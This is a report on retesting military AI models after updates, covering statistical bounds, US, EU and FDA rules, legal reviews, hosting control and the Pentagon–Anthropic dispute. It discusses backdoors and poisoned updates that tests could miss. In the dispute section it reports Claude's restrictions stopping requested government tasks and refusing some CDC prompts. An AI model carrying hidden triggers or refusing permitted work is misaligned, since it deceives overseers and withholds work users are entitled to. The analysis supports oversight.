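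Experts can still make some use of the earlier test results by examining the disagreements, because only new errors count against the new version. Suppose 3,000 paired runs produce 20 disagreements. If the experts identify those 20 ships, rather than all 3,000, and find that the new version never gave a false warship label that the old one had avoided, the bound on new errors is 0.1% and the total is again 0.2%.

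This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that both sets of photographs are random samples of the traffic the claim is about. Photographs of the same ferry may not be independent trials. If success depends entirely on which ferry is in the picture, 3,000 photographs of 30 ferries give state A only 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. If state B measures *d* in paired runs on photographs from its own waters, it also needs a bound on the old version's failure rate there. It cannot use the rate measured in state A's waters, because the old version might fail more often on state B's ships.

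The formula also can't rule out a backdoor, which random photographs would rarely trigger. The engineers must set the number of trials beforehand. If they keep adjusting the model until one run of 300 has no failures, they have chosen a lucky run, and the true rate may be well above 1%.

### Why a change of weights is hard to confine

Programmers can often show that a change to ordinary software affects only one module, a part of the program that exchanges data with the rest only through a defined interface. Suppose the integrator rewrites the module that looks up hull numbers. The rest of Shipwatch sends the module a number and receives a record from the register. The programmers can list every place in the code that uses the module. If the new version still returns the same records without taking more time or memory, the tests of the other parts still count.

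A model's weights have no such interfaces. Each answer depends on a very large number of weights, and the same weights help to identify trawlers, ferries and frigates. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks. Even if the integrator fine-tunes Shipwatch only on photographs of patrol boats, it has no list of the other answers that the adjusted weights affect.

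State B's adapter looks more like a module because it is a separate file. It adds UV*x* to the W*x* that a table computes from a list of numbers *x*, and it is certain to have no effect only when V*x* is zero, meaning that *x* is at right angles to all 16 rows of V. Although *x* has 4,096 dimensions, a list computed from a real photograph will almost never meet this condition exactly. The adapter therefore changes the table's result at least slightly for nearly every photograph, including daylight photographs it was never meant for, and later layers may shrink or magnify the change.

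Engineers can, however, control from outside the model when an update applies. State B could keep the adapter separate and have an ordinary program switch it on only for infrared pictures. The daylight answers would come from the same weights as before, so daylight tests of those weights would still count. If the new adapter performed badly, state B could delete it and recover the old configuration exactly. State B would lose both advantages if it merged the adapter into the weights and discarded the original file.

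### How much evidence can good design preserve?

Some engineers would object that this overstates the model's importance. A well-designed military system surrounds the model with ordinary software, limits on what it may do and people who check its answers. On this view, changing the weights undermines only the evidence about the weights, and the rest of the assurance case still holds.

Kelly and McDermid recommend building safety margins and different kinds of evidence into a safety case so that it can withstand change. In their example, a nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then found a flaw in the analysis tool. The claim still held because the measurements supported it separately and by a wide margin, although they thought it best to repeat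 the analysis with a corrected tool.

Margins help with models too. State A allowed false warship reports in up to 1% of photographs and had shown that the model's rate was at most 0.1%, so the main claim would still hold if the bound for the compressed version were 0.2%. Diverse evidence helps less. In the reactor example, the fault was in the tool and the control system had not changed. If programmers had changed the system's code, both the analysis and the measurements would have been in doubt. Similarly, photograph tests, sea trials and attempts to fool Shipwatch all test the same weights, so replacing the weights puts all the results in question.

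Tests of a run-time limit remain valid after every model update if the limit works regardless of what the model produces. For example, if a simple program rejects any label that is not on a list of 40 vessel types, crews will never see a label outside that list, whichever weights are running. The same is true of a rule that lets Shipwatch display a label but not send a command to a weapon.

Other limits depend on how the model behaves. A rule might accept a warship label only when the model gives it a probability of at least 90%. The program will still enforce this rule after an update, but the labels it accepts may be wrong more often than before. Requiring two photographs to get the same label has the same weakness, because one model labels both and can make the same mistake twice.

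Human checks are the least certain of the three. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British trains that sounds when a train passes a signal at danger. A safety case may assume that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they can learn to cancel it without thinking. An update to Shipwatch that causes more false alarms could make its operators less careful in the same way. Suppose the old model gives a false warship label in 0.1% of photographs and operators catch 90% of these errors, so 0.01% of photographs keep a false label. The new model's error rate is 1%, and operators who have grown tired of false alarms catch only half, leaving 0.5%. The error rate after human checks has risen 50-fold, although the model's own rate has risen only tenfold. The new mistakes could also be harder to spot, even if they are no more frequent.

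Dividing a system into modules does not fully contain the effects of a change either. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with three AI systems. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the first system then releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The same risk estimate now describes a different group of patients, so the ward system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

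The objection is therefore right about claims that hold whatever answer the model gives, and about parts of the system that never use its answers, but wrong about claims of how often things go wrong. State B could keep its test results for the label filter and the cockpit display, but would have to re-examine the operators' exercise records and the photograph tests.

### Two civil rules for sorting changes

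Civil regulators have the same problem with medical devices and other AI products, and two of them, one American and one European, have tried to decide in advance which changes need a new review. A ministry could copy either rule into a contract, though neither would bind the two ministries in the Shipwatch example.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled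 Device* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

The plan needs to be specific. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which covers a parallel draft for devices in general, explains that the manufacturer should set its pass criteria in advance and show which test methods apply to each change. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* says the FDA wants "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", not a list of every change the manufacturer might make.

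The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a product meets the legal requirements) after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. CERRE explains that Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may make a system count as new.

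| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer prepares | Specific changes, test methods, pass criteria and an assessment of risks | A first assessment that may foresee later changes |
| Who reviews it | The FDA | An outside body for some systems, the provider itself for many others |
| A change within the plan | No new application | No new assessment |
| A change outside it | The FDA's ordinary rules decide whether a new application is necessary | A new assessment if the change affects compliance or intended purpose |

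A new European assessment can reuse some earlier test results. CERRE cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which says that manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For an AI model, though, most of the effort goes into showing that an aspect is unaffected.

The European definition is also harder to apply in advance, because it depends on a change's effects. A provider may have to test an update to find out whether it affects compliance and so needs a new assessment. CERRE lists several doubtful cases involving a system that ranks job applicants: retraining on the last 12 months of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, and a supplier's replacement of the underlying general-purpose model. Whether the replacement needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it. CERRE notes that providers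 can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad one could let large changes through without a new check. The FDA's insistence on a few specific changes is better designed to prevent this.

*Article 96* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE was still waiting for them in June 2026. Nobody has experience with the rule yet. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

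The European rules would suit state B better than the American plan in one respect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, covers cases where another company modifies a system and becomes legally responsible for it. The original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had already clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. If the integrator had a similar duty towards state B, state B could get the 16-bit version it needs for paired runs.

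State B could use the FDA's format for its own adapter. The plan might let the state retrain the adapter once a year on new recordings from the same infrared cameras, as long as the hash of the base model's weights stays the same. The plan would require 3,000 paired runs against the previous adapter and expert review of every disagreement. A single new false warship label, a new camera or a new base model would send the adapter back for full testing. Such a plan works for changes state B makes itself, but it cannot cover an update the integrator installs without telling anyone.

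## What do defence rules require after a model is changed?

The FDA and the EU tell civil manufacturers which changes reopen an approval. Armed forces have their own rules, and those of the United States are public and detailed. They come from the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department's policies are mandatory, while its testing guidance is generally optional, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. To see what the rules would mean for Shipwatch, suppose state A is the United States.

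### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The same Shipwatch weights could fall under either definition or neither. On an aircraft where Shipwatch only displays labels, it is not a weapon and the directive does not apply. If the navy used the labels to point out targets to a missile crew, Shipwatch would probably be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes software that identifies potential targets and alerts operators to them. A launcher that fired by itself at any vessel Shipwatch labelled a warship would be an autonomous weapon.

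Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as one that protects a ship from a salvo of missiles.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the old ones, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so whether an update needs review depends largely on how broadly officials worded that approval. An approval for "an image classifier that detects warships" would still cover new weights however many mistakes the model made, while an approval for one file, identified by its hash, would not cover any update. CERRE found that the EU's rule also leaves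 room for strategic wording.

The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgement. If a service or agency asks, a working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review.

The threshold for testing is much lower. Once a weapon has been through its initial operational tests (trials in realistic conditions), any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features have not got worse. This applies to semi-autonomous weapons too. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this testing.

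Suppose the navy has built the launcher and the officials have approved it. The directive would treat later changes roughly like this:

| Change to the launcher | New senior review? | New tests? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, with the same targets and waters | Only if the algorithms differ enough to fall outside the approval | Yes |
| A 4-bit copy of the same weights | As above, and a service could easily argue that they don't | Yes |
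| Patrol boats added to the list of targets | Very likely | Yes |
| A move to crowded fishing grounds, with no change to any file | Yes, if the approval did not cover such waters | If the service's monitoring shows that they are necessary |

The last row depends on the owning service's separate duty to monitor the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more testing. That duty would cover smugglers starting to use a new type of boat, but only if someone notices the change.

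The directive's most specific instructions suit ordinary software better than a model. Testers must look for new "operating states", which for the launcher might be searching, tracking and firing. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. New weights could change which boats the launcher starts tracking without changing the three states or the permitted moves between them. The general duty to test any change would still apply to such an update, but the update might not trigger a new operational test of the whole system.

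Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires tests showing that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so it does not treat change itself as a danger. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

### The rules for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed procedures for operational testing of systems that contain AI, whether or not they are weapons. Each programme manager must write a maintenance plan with the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The manual sets no universal trigger, such as a percentage of changed answers, so programme managers set the criteria for retests that could delay their own programmes.

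The manual is stricter about records. Test plans must state when and how often the model trains, which regression tests (repeats of earlier tests to find what a change broke) each training requires, and how the model and its data have changed from version to version. They must also relate any change in performance to earlier test results. Testers have to keep one set of test data that the developers never see. The manual also tells them to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data, trained models and configuration records. With that access, state A's testers could find the data broker's pictures.

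The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model when it moves to a different platform, which is the step that separates state A's Shipwatch from state B's. Testers must also support a way for units to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Shipwatch's base model is generative because it accepts images and text and writes its answers, so the manual doesn't apply to it. If the integrator had trained a simple classifier to choose one of 40 vessel types, the manual would apply in full. Two products that do the same job for the same crew could therefore face different retesting rules.

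Shipwatch would still need some operational testing. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), covers software-intensive systems in general, so it presumably applies to generative models too.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has the same gap, because it leaves generative AI to future releases. The guidebook covers developmental testing, the earlier tests that help engineers improve a design. Because AI systems change so quickly, it recommends involving testers from the start of development and continuing to validate systems after fielding, instead of relying on a series of separate test events.

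A newer rule may partly fill the gap. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) applies to nearly all of the department's software. Everything that runs on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components and how it was built. For each "AI-enabled capability", officials must set measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the system meets them, and monitor them continuously in operation.

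That clause has no exemption for generative AI, so it could be the closest thing to a binding testing rule for a system like Shipwatch. But it appears under the heading "AI in Software Development", next to rules about programmers who use AI to write code, so officials could read it as applying only to software development. It also doesn't specify whether a new version of a model counts as a new deployment. If it doesn't count as one, an official could install new weights first and rely on the monitoring to reveal any decline in performance.

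| Document | Binding within the department? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | In force since January 2023; the president ordered an update in June 2026 |
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes, except for generative AI and reinforcement learning | Apparently in force, since the September 2026 instruction still relies on the policy behind it |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | No | First release, from February 2025 |
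| Instruction 8430.01 | Yes | In force since 8 September 2026 |

These documents bind American officials and, through contracts, their suppliers, but not state B. None of the retesting rules requires anyone to tell an ally that a change has triggered new tests.

### Has the update to Directive 3000.09 appeared?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review of the directive every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also bars suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's approval.

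There is no clear public sign that the department has issued the update. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate*, published in the week of the deadline, treats it as still to come. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules, although officials planning long programmes should expect it to change.

The White House also ordered that standard methods for testing national security AI, including systems already in service, be ready within 120 days, by 3 October. Advisers must review the methods before publication, and some may stay classified. If the methods cover generative models, they could fill the gap in the manual, but an ally might not be able to read them.

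### When does a changed weapon need a new legal review?

Allies have their own testing rules. Britain's is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and its first part, from November 2024, is a mandatory directive for the Ministry of Defence. Britain, Australia and Canada are also parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains a duty that can apply when a weapon changes. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

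The article does not mention modified weapons, so lawyers have to decide when a changed weapon counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broad view that states should review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and should review a weapon again if it changes after passing a review.

After a model is retrained, the question is whether the change could alter a conclusion in the earlier review. New weights do not make a warhead's fragments more harmful, so that part of the review still holds. But the law also prohibits weapons that a force cannot direct at a specific military target, and the launcher's ability to tell a warship from a ferry depends on the weights. A lawyer's opinion on this point relies on test results, so an update that invalidates those results removes the opinion's factual basis, even though the law has not changed.

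Suppose state B's lawyers approved the launcher for use against large warships in open water, based on evidence that Shipwatch gives a false warship label in at most 0.1% of photographs. An update that adds small patrol boats to the targets clearly needs a new review, but one that corrects a spelling mistake on the display does not. Fine-tuned weights are a less clear case, because nobody knows whether the false-label rate is still at most 0.1% until someone tests the new weights.

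Lawyers cannot write a fresh opinion every month for every system, but they could attach conditions to the first one. The opinion could list the permitted targets and waters, the highest acceptable error rates and the tests that each update must pass. It would cover any update that met every condition, and any other update would go back to the lawyers. This would work much like the FDA's change control plan, and unannounced updates would defeat both.

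The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive goes further than Article 36 by expressly requiring legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Because this requirement does not include the word "substantially", an update that does not need a new senior review could still need a legal one, depending on the separate directives that govern legal reviews.

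Congress has since amended an earlier act to add provisions on legal reviews in connection with approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The section's title refers to notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

State B cannot simply adopt state A's legal opinion. Article 36 applies to a state that acquires a weapon as well as to one that develops it, and state B may have different treaty obligations and operate in different waters. It is less clear whether the article covers Shipwatch if the system only displays labels to an aircrew. A lawyer might regard it as ordinary equipment, or as part of a method of warfare if commanders routinely use its output to choose targets.

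### Thirty days from release to service

All these rules depend on somebody having time to test, review and approve. The Department of War (2026) set a much faster pace in its AI strategy of 9 January, under which its chief digital and AI office must work with suppliers so that the forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Speed of delivery becomes "a primary procurement criterion". The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and it creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

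The strategy does not order anyone to field an untested model. But the models it calls for within 30 days are the leading commercial ones, most of which are generative, and the testing manual does not cover generative models. The models with the tightest deadline therefore have the fewest binding test rules. Directive 3000.09's own urgent waiver leaves in place the duty to test a changed weapon, but the board could presumably waive even that duty, because the directive is department policy and not statute.

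The strategy's case is mainly about competition. It describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its supporters could add the humanitarian argument that people also die when a model is outdated. If the new version of Shipwatch mistakes fewer ferries for warships, each week of testing leaves crews working with avoidable errors.

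An invented example shows when this argument holds. Suppose the fleet takes 2,000 photographs a day. The old version gives a false warship label in 0.1% of them, or two a day, and a good update would cut that to one. One update in ten has a hidden fault that raises the figure to 20 a day. Testing would catch the fault but takes 30 days. If the navy tests first, crews see 60 false labels from the old version during those 30 days.

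If the navy installs the update at once, the total depends on *D*, the number of days before crews notice a faulty update and go back to the old version:

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (20*D* + 2 × (30 − *D*)) = 33 + 1.8*D*

This is less than 60 when *D* is below 15, so with these numbers, immediate fielding is better on average only if crews would discover a bad update within about two weeks.

Crews may well take longer to notice a fault. OpenAI recognised within days that its 2025 update flattered users, but the three bugs in Anthropic's service went on for weeks. A crew that sees "warship" on a screen often never learns what the ship really was, so it is unlikely to notice that false labels have become more common. The calculation also counts every false label equally. That is reasonable if an officer checks each one, but if the launcher acts on the label, a single error could sink a ferry, and restoring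 the old version would not undo the harm.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related objection to the 90-day deadline for the new directive. In a June 2026 letter, he questioned whether the administration had analysed how the changes could increase the risk to American troops, including from friendly fire. He also noted that an incident could lead to restrictions on US access, basing or overflight rights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. This is a serious concern for allies because their territory and troops would be involved.

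### Is testing what slows the Pentagon down?

GAO's audit gives some support to both sides. In 2025, the Pentagon's major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019. Programme offices often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO disagrees, arguing that tests typically reveal trouble that began years earlier with unrealistic plans. On this view, a programme that cut its tests would still have the defects but discover them only in service.

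GAO also criticises how the Pentagon tests. It compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

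The audit covers whole weapon programmes, not model updates, so it cannot show whether 30 days is enough. It does suggest that programmes usually have to choose between fast fielding and thorough testing partly because they leave tests until late. A programme that already has test data, automated tools and an agreed pass mark can check an update much faster than one that must first create them.

For Shipwatch, much of the work would fit into 30 days. If each version takes two seconds per photograph, running 3,000 photographs through both takes less than three and a half hours on one computer. Experts might need a few days to examine the photographs on which the two versions disagree. The navy could then run the new version beside the old one on real patrols, showing engineers both answers but crews only the old version's. At 2,000 photographs a day, a week of patrols would give 14,000 comparisons.

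An exercise with real operators is needed to show how crews react to the new version's mistakes, because silent running does not test this. Thirty days looks feasible for a system that only displays labels to a trained crew, if the navy has prepared. It looks much less realistic for the launcher, which might also need a new legal review and trials of the whole weapon.

The September 2026 instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, partly follows this approach. It requires testing throughout a program's life and a way to restore an earlier version. Automated tests supply part of the evidence, and independent government testers must still check the software's cyber defences periodically.

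The Pentagon has been cutting the office that would direct those arrangements. GAO reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the operational test office to drop functions that the law did not require and to reduce its civilian staff. A second order, in November 2025, called for less test oversight across the department. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to direct the testing of changed weapons. If it has too few staff to do so, a service could decide for itself what "appropriate" testing means, and there might be no outside check.

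### What Congress may add

Two proposals in Congress would turn parts of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. It would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Senate text became law, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive its requirements. Liang described the Senate draft's final passage as uncertain. The House committee's version leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

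The other proposal concerns suppliers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, are behind the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which was still only a proposal on 8 October 2026, when Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described it. The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Pentagon. They would have to report:

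- their security practices, and who has access to their models' weights and training
- national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model, within seven days of discovering that the issue is material

At least once every 90 days, each company would also have to certify that the information it had submitted was still accurate and complete.

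This would give the Pentagon regular information that it may not get now, and the seven-day rule could alert it to a fault like Anthropic's bugs. But a certificate doesn't test the model's performance, so a company could truthfully certify its security practices even if an update had made its model worse at identifying ships, as long as nobody had recognised the decline as a material problem. If the forces also met the 30-day target and a company released a model every month, three new models could enter service between certificates.

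The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest model developers, but it could easily miss an integrator like Shipwatch's. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so State B would learn about stolen weights or a faulty update only if the Pentagon or the supplier chose to pass the warning on.

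## Who can change a model once an ally depends on it?

All of these rules work only if someone can hold back a new version until the tests are finished. Whether state B can do that for Shipwatch depends mainly on where the model runs and who has the files.

### Three hosting arrangements

State B's coastal headquarters uses a hosted service, sending photographs to the integrator's server. The integrator can install new weights there at any time, and the next photograph then goes to the new version without headquarters' approval. Some suppliers let customers request a particular dated version, but this only postpones the change until the supplier retires that version. OpenAI decided when to release the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and when to withdraw it.

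Under the second arrangement, the supplier delivers a copy of the model to a government network. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, this way. Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version on prompts that resembled real work before the Pentagon approved it. Under this arrangement, a government can refuse an update by leaving the old version running. If it does update, it can return to the old version if somebody has kept the files and the licence still allows their use.

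State B's patrol aircraft use the third arrangement. State B holds the weights, so an update arrives as a file that the state's engineers install or reject.

| | Hosted by the supplier | Copy on a government network | Weights held by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does an update arrive? | The supplier changes its own servers | The supplier delivers a new model to the network | The state receives files and installs them |
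| Who approves it? | The supplier | The government in charge of the network | The state |
| Can the user refuse it? | Only while the supplier still offers the old version | The government can, but an ally with an account on its network can't | Yes |
| Can the user go back? | Only if the supplier restores the old version | If the government kept a usable copy | If the state kept the old files |
| Who can cut off access? | The supplier | The government in charge of the network | Nobody from a distance, unless the software needs an online licence check |

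Even under the third arrangement, state B controls only part of the configuration, and state A can still change the answers the model gives on state B's aircraft by editing the ship register. None of the three arrangements gives a user any right to the next version, which mattered a great deal in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about?

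The dispute was about whether a supplier may forbid certain military uses of its model and, separately, whether the supplier could interfere with a model that the forces already relied on.

The Pentagon and Anthropic first argued over how the military could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

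Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command determine how the military uses its tools, and that no contractor should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

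On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

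### Could Anthropic alter Claude or switch it off?

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Among other evidence, he cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude in that operation.

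Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. Claude Gov contained a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Most of this description comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work, so it is not independent evidence. But the government offered nothing to contradict it, and relied on the same declaration when it described the Pentagon's testing.

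The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually said that it feared a "poisoned" new version and that access to the running model was not its "true concern".

That fear has a sound technical basis. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace a deployed one rather than patching it, and tests could miss a backdoor in the new model if they did not include its trigger. However, every supplier's models carry the same risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

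A new version that openly refuses more requests is much easier to catch than one with a backdoor. Testers can give the old and new versions the same few thousand military prompts and count the refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude did refuse some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Training determines what each version of Claude refuses, but Anthropic can't add a refusal to a version after delivering it. The two courts that heard the case can therefore both be right, though their findings seem to contradict each other. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use on the Pentagon, while the appeals court in Washington noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude.

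### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and each led to its own lawsuit.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
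| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit a definition aimed at covert sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin considered this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

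In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The disagreement about the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The court held that the law does not require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

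The majority did not find that Anthropic had a kill switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

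Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagreed much more about the government's motives than about how Claude works. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The San Francisco ruling therefore leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

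The majority's point about the next version is more useful to an ally, whatever the ally thinks of the dispute. State B could have perfect proof that nobody can reach the model on its aircraft and still depend on the supplier for every later improvement.

### How did Claude leave Maven?

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by about the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

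Neither Michael nor other accounts give a date for Maven's switch. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation in March, but the government argued in the San Francisco case that nobody had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Lin's temporary order of 26 March suspended the designation she was reviewing but allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers, so it does not settle the timing either. The public statements fit a switch at almost any time between March and the middle of the summer.

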